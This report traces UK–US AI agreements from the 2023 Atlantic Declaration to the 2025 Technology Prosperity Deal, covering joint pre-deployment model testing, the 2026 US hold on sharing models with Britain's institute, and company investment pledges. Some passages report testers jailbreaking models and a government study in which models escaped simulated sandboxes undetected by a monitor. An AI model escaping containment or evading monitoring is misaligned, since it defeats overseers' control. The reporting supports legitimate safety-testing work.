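# The UK–US AI partnership from the Atlantic Declaration to the Technology Prosperity Deal

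## The Atlantic Declaration of June 2023 and what it promised on AI

Since 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States have made three agreements that cover artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Joe Biden announced the Atlantic Declaration, a plan for economic and technological cooperation, on 8 June 2023. In April 2024, the two countries' AI safety institutes signed a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced AI models. On 18 September 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer and President Donald Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum that, as Verdict reported, covers AI, civil nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technologies.

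### Agreements without legal force

None of these documents is a treaty. A treaty binds a state under international law, and ministers in London must normally lay one before Parliament before they ratify it. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what governments intend to do together, normally without legal force. A joint declaration is usually a looser political statement, sometimes with a list of plans attached. Verbs such as "intend to" and "will explore" signal that the commitments are not binding. According to LexisNexis' *FCDO signs Memorandum of Understanding with US on critical minerals supply chains*, a later UK–US memorandum expressly creates no binding obligations under domestic or international law, and either government can leave it on 30 days' written notice.

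Leaders can still use such a text to direct their officials' work, set dates and create committees, all within powers they already hold. They cannot use it to change a statute, spend money that a legislature has not approved, or bind the next government. If one side stops carrying it out, the other cannot enforce it in court.

The Atlantic Declaration contains some promises that the two governments could carry out themselves and others that needed Congress. The governments could set up a council of investors with little more than invitations. But Biden needed Congress to make Britain a "domestic source" under the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president fund strategic industries, so he promised only to ask lawmakers for the change. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, observed in *In U.K. Relations, Biden Administration Substitutes “Declarations” for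 Action* that most of the plan lay within the administration's control, as part of a complaint that Washington offered its partners talk and no concessions.

### Frontier models and the case for testing them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released that March. Developers train such a model on enormous quantities of text and other data rather than programming its abilities one by one, so they find out what it can do largely by trying it.

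Officials worried that a model might help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and that later systems might act in ways their operators could not control. The companies selling the models held most of the evidence on these questions, so officials took an interest in pre-deployment testing, in which outside testers examine a model before its developer releases it. At that stage the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but testers who find none may not have looked in the right way.

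### The text of June 2023

The Biden administration's *Joint Statement—The Atlantic Declaration* (2023) consists of a political statement and an action plan with five areas of work:

1. leadership in critical and emerging technologies;
2. technology protection, economic security and supply chains;
3. an "inclusive and responsible digital transformation";
4. clean energy;
5. defence, health security and space.

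The Declaration covers AI mainly in its third area, alongside data. AI also gets a single line in the first area, after quantum technologies, telecoms, synthetic biology and semiconductors. In both passages, the two governments promise to speed up their joint work on AI and concentrate on its "safe and responsible development".

The Declaration was less specific about AI safety than about telecoms or semiconductors. For telecoms, the governments named 5G, 6G and Open RAN, an approach to building mobile networks from different manufacturers' parts. For semiconductors, they named advanced materials and gave a starting date. They named no joint project, budget or testing body for AI safety. The only AI safety item with a date was the first global summit on the subject, which Sunak planned to hold in Britain that year. The United States welcomed the plan and committed to attend "at a high level".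 The Declaration mentioned testing only as part of the summit's agenda, which was to include ways to evaluate and monitor risks from AI.

Two weeks after the announcement, Phoebe Li and Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy argued in *The Atlantic Declaration Action Plan (ADAPT)* (2023) that the governments had left their main terms undefined. The wording makes that complaint hard to dispute. They saw the same fault in Britain's own AI policy. The White Paper of March 2023 rested on five principles, such as fairness and transparency, which they said would mean little until someone wrote technical standards for them. They also contrasted the talk of "comprehensive engagement" with the small part that civil society and consumers had so far played in setting rules.

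Two more commitments dealt with data. The governments planned to collaborate on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are techniques for learning from data without exposing the people in it. Hospitals can, for example, train a shared model while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers. The collaboration was explicitly meant to support the training of "responsible AI models". The governments also committed "in principle" to a data bridge, an arrangement to ease the transfer of personal data. According to the UK government's *UK and US launch first-of-its kind economic partnership*, the bridge would make transfers easier for some 55,000 British businesses and save them an estimated £92.4 million a year, or about £1,700 per business.

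Sunak and Biden framed the Declaration as a whole around economic security rather than safety, calling it "a new economic security framework". The second area of work fits that description. In it, the governments committed to aligning their export controls, investment screening, sanctions and research security to stop sensitive technologies with both civilian and military uses from leaking to rivals. They wanted to keep their companies' money and expertise from strengthening the armed forces of "countries of concern". They also raised "intangible transfers", meaning know-how or software that crosses a border without any physical goods. The second area does not mention AI by name, but the first lists AI and semiconductors among the technologies that shape national security. The governments also planned a Strategic Technologies Investor Council, which would bring investors together with national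 security experts to find gaps in funding.

Sunak did not secure a trade agreement. HuffPost UK's *Sunak Hails ‘Atlantic Declaration’ Despite Abandoning UK-US Free Trade Deal* reported that David Lammy, then Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, said the Conservatives had failed to deliver the comprehensive deal they had promised in their 2019 manifesto.

### The data bridge

The data bridge went further than any other digital promise because ministers turned it into law. British law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not protect it well enough. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement covering transfers to the United States. Businesses then had to put their own safeguards in place and assess the risks before sending data there, the law firm CMS explains in *UK-US data bridge now live*.

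The UK government's *UK-US data bridge* (2023) describes the steps that removed this burden. On 18 September 2023 the US Attorney General designated Britain a "qualifying state", which lets people in Britain seek redress if they believe that American authorities have unlawfully accessed their data for national security purposes. Three days later Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, laid regulations before Parliament under the Data Protection Act 2018. They came into force on 12 October. The bridge covers only transfers from Britain to American companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, a certification scheme, and its UK extension. It is not specific to AI, and companies can use it for payroll records as well as training data.

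Britain's Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, gave Parliament only a qualified assurance about the arrangement and, as JD Supra recounts, identified four areas of risk. Li and Ruiz Diaz had gone further in June. They warned that a data bridge to America could endanger Britain's data flows with the EU if ministers ignored the problems that had ended the earlier arrangement. They also objected to a bill that would require foreign data protection to be only "not materially lower" than Britain's, rather than "essentially equivalent" to it.

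About half of this has proved correct. Parliament did adopt the lower test, in a later law that took effect in February 2026. But Cañibe (2026) points out in *Schrems III and the UK-US Data Bridge* that the European Commission had already reviewed that law when it renewed its approval of British data protection for six years on 19 December 2025. The more serious threat came in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the certification scheme on which both the European framework and the British bridge depend. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems wants the European framework annulled because of the ruling. Cañibe, a corporate lawyer, argues that the bridge would not automatically fall with it, since British ministers now apply a different test, but concedes that they would find an adverse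 European judgment highly persuasive.

Both remain in force for now. A separate appeal against the European framework is pending at the EU's top court, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. In November 2026, the officials who run the framework on each side said the Supreme Court's ruling did not threaten it (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

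### Bletchley Park and the two institutes

Sunak held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire. Biden kept the American promise by sending Vice President Kamala Harris. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI that, like the Atlantic Declaration, is not binding. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should take part in testing models before and after release, though the companies' commitment was voluntary.

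Both governments used the summit to found AI testing bodies. Sunak turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team formed earlier that year, into the AI Safety Institute. Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department placed inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Atlantic Declaration had secured American attendance at the summit, but it deserves little credit for the institutes, which Sunak and Biden had not mentioned in June. Each government decided on its own to build a testing team, and they agreed to work together only in the memorandum of April 2024.

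### Keeping score

The action plan called for senior officials from the White House and Downing Street to meet "biannually". The two countries' national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Sir Tim Barrow, chaired the first meeting at the White House on 21 May 2024, more than eleven months after the announcement. The UK government's *Atlantic Declaration Action Plan* lists the AI safety memorandum and the data bridge among the achievements, along with new dialogues on sanctions and biological security. The talks on future work focused instead on how to promote growth in quantum technology, biotechnology and AI to the countries' "mutual competitive advantage", and how to use investment screening and export controls to keep advanced technology from hostile actors. The investor council held its first meeting at the White House the same day.

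BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic business lobby, kept its own tally. It sorted the Declaration into sixteen commitments and marked each green, amber or red. In December 2023 Lentini, Adam and Edwards (2023), in *Atlantic Declaration Progress Review*, gave three greens, twelve ambers and one red, and picked out the AI summit, the data bridge and sanctions as the areas of notable progress. A year after the announcement Lentini, Adam and Edwards (2024), in *An Opportunity Not to be Missed*, counted eight greens, six ambers and two reds. For the commitments that bear on AI, they recorded the following:

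| Commitment | December 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workplan on critical and emerging technologies, due June 2024 | No public workplan | Little visible progress; the main technology dialogue had missed its second meeting |
| Strategic Technologies Investor Council, due June 2024 | Not yet in being | First meeting on 21 May 2024 |
| British consultation on export controls, due by the end of 2023 | No consultation yet | Consultation on hold until after the election; new semiconductor controls in line with American ones |
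| Data bridge | Active since 12 October 2023 | No change |
| AI safety summit | Took place on 1–2 November 2023 | April 2024 memorandum on testing |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | No progress | No progress |

The rise from three greens to eight somewhat overstates the governments' progress. In the first review, green meant that they had met a commitment, but in the second, Lentini and colleagues also gave it for substantial progress. Export controls, for example, were rated green although the promised consultation had not happened. The lobby urged officials to put five commitments first: the technology workplan, the investor council, clean energy supply chains, civil nuclear power and defence trade. AI safety was not listed separately.

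The change to export controls deserves more attention than the reviews gave it. In April 2024 Britain aligned its rules on technology for AI-enabling semiconductors with America's. This binding change directly affected who can build advanced AI, although it came under the Declaration's work on security, which does not mention AI. The reviewers found no results from the collaboration on privacy-enhancing technologies, which the governments had linked to responsible AI.

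### After both governments changed

Sunak called a general election the day after the White House meeting and lost it to Starmer's Labour Party in July 2024. Labour initially kept the Declaration. In November, *Trade agreements* (Oppong-Asare, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, still listed the departments responsible for each area. The National Security Secretariat in the Cabinet Office had overall charge.

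Two months after Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, a member of Parliament asked what Labour had done to deliver the action plan. Doughty (2025) replied for the Foreign Office in *USA* that the previous government had agreed the Declaration with the Biden administration, and that Labour's approach to its initiatives was "case-by-case". Doughty gave two examples, neither concerning AI safety: a meeting of the nuclear energy committee in August 2024 and a second meeting of the investor council that November. The government now wanted an economic deal with the new administration, with advanced technology "at its core".

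Either government could move on from the Declaration without repealing it or giving notice. The data bridge survived because it rested on British regulations, and the institutes survived because each government had set up its own. The other commitments depended on whether ministers still wanted to pursue them. In October 2025 the trade minister Chris Bryant told Parliament about the new Technology Prosperity Deal, which built on the tariff agreement reached with Trump that May. Bryant (2025) called the new deal the "first ever UK-US tech agreement".

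## Testing AI models together: the April 2024 memorandum and the two institutes

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. It set out how the institutes their governments had founded the previous November would work together. Within eight months the institutes had jointly tested an unreleased American model, and they kept working together after both countries changed government. But the UK institute depends on American companies for most of the models it tests, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to hold new models back.

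### What the institutes agreed to do

Neither government appears to have released the full text of the memorandum. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists five joint activities that the institutes "intend" to do. It does not cover how long the arrangement lasts, how either side can leave it, or how the institutes protect companies' secrets.

The first is a shared approach to evaluating models. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a method for scoring the results, and the score depends heavily on the set-up. The same model may do much better if testers let it try ten times instead of once, or give it software tools. Institutes that use the same methods can compare their results and reuse each other's work. The most lasting product is probably Inspect, the UK institute's free program for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s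 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States.

The institutes also planned "at least one" joint test of a publicly accessible model. This was a modest commitment, since testers do not need a company's permission to examine a model that anyone can use. The institutes met it in November 2024, when they and their counterpart in Singapore led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with published weights.

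The other three activities were joint technical research, information sharing, and staff exchanges. The institutes promised only to "explore" the exchanges. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts matters because a company that lets one institute examine an unreleased model can set conditions on who else sees the results, and the memorandum leaves those conditions in place.

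Donelan gave Parliament the same list two weeks later, in the written statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), and added that the institutes were already aligning their methods to prepare for the next generation of models. Neither the summary nor the statement contains any commitment on access to unreleased models, either to help the other country's institute obtain it or not to obstruct it. This omission caused no trouble as long as both governments wanted companies to share their models.

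### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes first used the memorandum to share test results in June 2024. The American company Anthropic gave the UK institute its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release, and the UK institute passed its results to the US institute. On 29 August the US institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. From then on, both institutes could examine the same unreleased model at the same time.

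They did so that autumn with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic supplied the model, and staff at the two institutes ran what they described as separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. To judge how much was new, they ran the same tasks on models already on the market, namely the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October, and published them on 19 November in *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test*. The main scores were as follows:

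| Task | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US institute | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK institute | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US institute | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK institute | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK institute | 47% | 35% |

Most of these figures are the share of tasks the model completed. For the score on improving a machine-learning model, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the best improvement that humans had managed.

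In biology, the model did worse than human experts on most research tasks but better on interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The most worrying result was that both institutes could routinely use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, to get answers that the model should have refused to give. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

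In hacking tests, the American institute placed the model slightly behind its best competitor, and the British institute placed it ahead. The institutes used different tasks, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that the institutes were still far from a common way of measuring models seven months after agreeing to develop a shared approach. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and staff. They did not say whether Anthropic should release the model, and they had no power to block its release.

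The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 model, followed the same pattern. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. This time they tested hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The US institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The difference came mainly from cryptography problems that no other model had solved. On tasks that involved improving machine-learning models, o1 scored 48%, about the same as the best comparison model.

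These scores are now out of date. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that OpenAI classifies its Astra model of September 2026 as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Under the 2024 procedure, which is still in use, the company decides whether to hand over a model, the institutes test it and report back to the company, and the public learns the results after release, if at all.

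### Paris and the new names

Both governments changed how they talked about AI in 2025. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, Britain and the United States did not sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that some sixty countries, including China, signed. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In a speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against heavy regulation and what he saw as excessive concern with safety. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and the two governments' stated reasons did differ.

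Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller for the institute's testers than the new name suggests, because their tests of Claude had mostly covered biology, hacking and safeguards, and had not covered bias.

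On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its duties. He said that people had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the task of testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. It also gained duties that had little to do with safety: serving as the industry's main point of contact in government, studying the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The UK institute has no comparable duty to promote its country's companies.

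The working relationship survived. In September 2025, days before the Technology Prosperity Deal called for the two bodies to cooperate further, OpenAI and Anthropic each described security work with both. Government testers had looked for weaknesses in the companies' products and in the safeguards against misuse, in some cases with access that ordinary users do not get, and the companies had fixed the problems the testers found. The testers were now helping companies repair systems over several months, whereas the two tests of 2024 had mostly measured what a model could do.

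### Washington takes control of access

In 2026 the American government began to decide who could use the most capable AI models. The immediate cause was the models' skill at hacking. In June the administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. A group of cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that the ban could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). The administration later restored access, but foreign governments had seen how quickly the United States could withdraw it.

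By July the administration was also deciding which individual customers could use certain models. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a programme that gave selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The companies had chosen the participants themselves, but Constantin (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government now had to approve their lists. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed.

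Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. Jones reports that this was the first time the company had excluded the institute before a release, and that only American organisations received the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". When asked about the omission, the Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic".

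The institute could still have used the generally available Fable 5.1, like any other customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. But Fable 5.1's extra safeguards block many requests in biology and cybersecurity, the abilities the institute most needs to measure. British testers also could have started only after the release. Anthropic did have METR, an American non-profit, carry out testing before release.

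British officials had a larger worry that Washington alone would come to review frontier models, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports talk of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The evidence was mixed at that point, since the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra the same week.

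On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before the report, President Trump had met Andy Burnham, by then Britain's prime minister, at the United Nations, and the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

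American officials wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because each additional organisation that holds it is another possible source of a leak. The argument is weaker against the UK institute, which had handled unreleased models for more than two years and whose findings help companies strengthen their safeguards.

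A senior official also told Politico that the companies were American and that conducting a US review first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The test of Astra seems inconsistent with that policy, unless American reviewers had finished with the model before British reviewers began. It is also unclear whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because the White House had asked it to. Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have complied so far, and Anthropic declined to comment.

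The UK institute's public response was restrained. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model, while ministers lobbied in private.

### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the institute early access without going against the White House's wishes. The hold had lasted 17 days since it was first reported.

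Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the change the next day and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access. Narayan also credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. But Narayan would not promise that the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

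Access resumed for at least one important model. On 2 December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study based on its pre-deployment testing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the models included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.2 is the successor to the model that Anthropic had withheld.

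One experiment shows why testers want that kind of access. They told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions. In the weakest of these sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute also tested a newer model, code-named DERWENT, whose maker it did not disclose. That model escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts.

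Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company valued its work with the institute and looked forward to more. White (2026) also declined the committee's request for the unredacted version of a METR report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. White cited commercial sensitivity and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

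### Would a legal power help?

The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it one. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations, but two years later the agreements are still voluntary.

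The case for a legal power starts with September, when the institute lost early access without anyone breaking a law, a publicly known contract or a published term of the 2024 memorandum. A company could also refuse access because it is behind schedule or expects an embarrassing result, and the models that most need outside testing may be the ones it least wants to share. Parliament could pass a law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Companies would then know that their competitors faced the same delay.

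One objection is that the threat may be too small, since Britain is a valuable but not essential market and a company could launch there later. Compulsion might also worsen access. The institute's best work has relied on unprotected versions of models and on help from the companies' engineers, and a company doing the legal minimum may offer neither. The most serious difficulty is that British law cannot overrule American law. If the US government prohibits an export, as it did in June, a company based and staffed in the United States will comply, whatever Parliament has enacted.

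A legal power would therefore work against a reluctant company but not a reluctant American government. The American government was the obstacle in late September 2026, while with Mythos 5.1 it may have been the company, the government or both. A statute could still have made a difference in September, because the request was not a legal order. The companies would have had a British legal duty to weigh against the request, and the White House would have had to decide whether to issue a formal ban on an ally.

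Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers and to take up neglected research, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This work would keep the institute useful during another interruption, but it would not replace examining a dangerous model before release.

Agreements with other allies cannot replace that either. Britain renewed its AI security partnership with Canada on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph's report, but Canada has no say over when OpenAI or Anthropic shares a model. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) closely resembles the 2024 memorandum, with shared information and a promise to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. It also adds the secure channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance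 for sensitive reports.

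## The Technology Prosperity Deal: its text and the company investments announced with it

President Trump and Prime Minister Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit. Two days earlier, the British government had announced that technology companies would invest £31 billion in the country. The governments committed no money in the memorandum they signed, and the companies' pledges are not part of it, as the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out the next day in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal*. Some accounts treated the deal and the pledges as one. ITPro's *'It’s a strikingly unequal partnership'* called the deal a "$42 billion agreement", roughly the companies' total in dollars. Because the pledges are separate, the companies could change their plans without either government breaking a commitment.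 By late 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had each stepped back from a prominent project.

### Eight plans for AI

The deal's full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, lists eight areas of joint work on AI, the first two of which concern research. Science agencies in both countries intend to run "flagship" programmes that build AI models and datasets for biotechnology, fusion energy, and the treatment of cancer and of rare and chronic diseases. They would pay for some of this jointly and share computing power through existing national schemes. They also plan to work on automated laboratories, where machines carry out experiments with little human help.

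Some of this was already possible. In *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis for the lobby group BritishAmerican Business, Lentini and Adam (2025) note that the main public research funders had agreed in 2023 to accept joint proposals from British and American scientists, and ask for details of what the flagship programmes would add. A month after the signing, Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that officials were still working out the projects with their American counterparts and that it was "too early to comment on their value" (Parallel Parliament, *Research*, 2025).

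In the third area, NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for space missions, including exploration of the Moon and Mars. The memorandum makes AI a formal part of the two agencies' long-standing cooperation.

The fourth is "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", which the governments do not define. Sunak's government had called its approach to AI regulation "pro-innovation" in 2023. Lentini and Adam treat the item as an opportunity for lighter British rules, and report that some of their members fear current policy will stifle innovation.

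The fifth area is more commercial. The governments intend to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. The plan covers both countries' products, but American companies have far more to sell at each level. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, described the result as the United States "exporting its world-class tech stack".

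The next two items are vaguer. The governments would explore ways to collaborate on secure AI infrastructure and hardware, and develop "the workforce of the future". Each country already had its own plans for skills. Britain, for example, had launched a scheme with industry in June 2025 to train 7.5 million workers by 2030. Lentini and Adam could not tell what a joint effort would contribute.

### A new purpose for the two institutes

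The eighth item is a single sentence on the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gives them "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The plans differ from those in their memorandum of April 2024 as follows:

| Subject | April 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding advanced models | Joint technical research on safety | "Improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities" |
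| Staff exchanges | To explore | To carry out |
| Testing | A shared approach to evaluations and at least one joint test | Best practices in metrology, the science of measurement; no joint test |
| Standards | Not among the five planned activities | Best practices in developing standards for AI models |
| Sharing information | Yes, within the limits of laws and contracts | Not mentioned |
| Stated aim | AI safety | "Secure AI innovation" |

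The governments kept the study of advanced capabilities and made the plan for staff exchanges slightly firmer. They added work on standards, which suits the American centre's new name and its role as a contact point for industry. They dropped the joint test and the explicit promise to share information.

Those omissions did not end the earlier arrangement. The governments state in the memorandum that they do not intend to alter any existing agreements between them, so the institutes could continue the work they had planned in 2024. The governments also mention evaluations in the introduction to the AI part, as a means to "enable adoption and advance our collective security". The institutes' measurements, which in 2024 were meant to find out whether models were dangerous, would now also help persuade customers to use the models.

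The AI part of the deal does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "responsible", although the Atlantic Declaration had called for the "safe and responsible development" of AI. The deal does use "safety" and "safe" elsewhere, promising "the highest standards of safety" in the nuclear part and aiming to keep both countries "safe, prosperous, and leading the pack" in the quantum part.

The two governments presented the sentence differently. The White House said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* refers in its notes to advancing "the science of AI security" and to standards that would promote "the safety of our citizens". The UK government still used the word "safety" to describe the AI plans, although the word does not appear in the AI part of the memorandum.

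### Nuclear power, quantum technology and China

Some other parts of the memorandum are more specific than the AI part. Nuclear regulators would aim to review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one. Both countries would stop relying on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028 and would coordinate fusion research and rules. For quantum technology, they plan a taskforce to compare the performance of quantum computers, a competition to find useful algorithms, and an exchange programme for industry. They would help universities and companies protect sensitive research from theft and foreign interference. They would also develop technology for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and press for their shared priorities in telecoms standards bodies.

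Hogan Lovells thinks competition with China lies behind these choices. The firm notes that the West fears losing its lead to China in every priority area, and that the text refers to security and defence throughout. It suggests that common standards and security rules could help Britain and America outpace China and restrict some Chinese companies' opportunities in British and American markets.

The governments name Russia in the memorandum but never mention China. Still, several passages fit the reading that the deal is meant to compete with China. The governments want to "beat strategic competitors to market dominance" in nuclear power, be first to build a useful quantum computer, and persuade allies to adopt similar research security. Competition with China explains the export item less well, since American companies would want to sell chips and models abroad even without a Chinese rival.

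### The £31 billion

The companies' money was mainly for data centres and the chips inside them, called graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the computing for AI. The British government listed these pledges:

| Company | Amount and period | Purpose | Relation to earlier plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion over four years | Cloud and AI infrastructure, continuing operations, and a supercomputer with Nscale | Its largest British commitment, but includes running costs |
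| Google | £5 billion over two years | Data centres, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind | Includes a data centre in Hertfordshire that was about to open |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion, no period stated | Data centres, including one in Scotland with DataVita | Raised its total over the past year to £2.5 billion |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion to 2030 | AI research teams and expansion of its UK business | Added to a five-year pledge from 2023 |
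| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion, no period stated | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire | Described as an initial investment |
| BlackRock | £500 million, no period stated | Data centres for businesses | Includes the expansion of a site west of London |
| Scale AI | £39 million over two years | A larger European headquarters in London | Expands an existing office |
| Nvidia | No sum stated | 120,000 GPUs with partners, and investment in start-ups | Its largest European rollout |
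| OpenAI | No sum stated | Stargate UK, a computing project with Nscale and Nvidia | Followed an agreement with the government in July 2025 |

The stated sums come to about £31.4 billion. The government credited the whole amount to American companies, but the total exceeds £31 billion only if it includes AI Pathfinder, which is British. The total also appears to include nothing from Nvidia or OpenAI, although officials named both among the companies committing the money. The defence think tank RUSI put Nvidia's contribution at £11 billion in *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*. Adding that figure to the total could count the same chips twice, once as Nvidia's investment and again as its customers' spending.

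Officials mentioned other plans but did not include them in the total. Amazon had announced £8 billion for data centres earlier in the year, and Oracle reaffirmed a planned $5 billion. Blackstone's funds projected £10 billion for a site in Northumberland.

Several of the announcements depended on one young British company, Nscale, which builds and rents out computing capacity. It would supply up to 60,000 of Nvidia's 120,000 GPUs, for use by both Microsoft and OpenAI. Nscale planned to install 23,040 of them for Microsoft in early 2027 at a 50-megawatt site in Loughton, Essex. Starmer called it the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", although it would mainly run Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

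OpenAI's pledge was the least firm of the major ones. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, OpenAI wrote that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, meaning it would consider using that capacity. It might increase the number to 31,000 over time. The chips would let OpenAI run its models inside Britain for public services, banks and national security work.

### What the companies had done by late 2026

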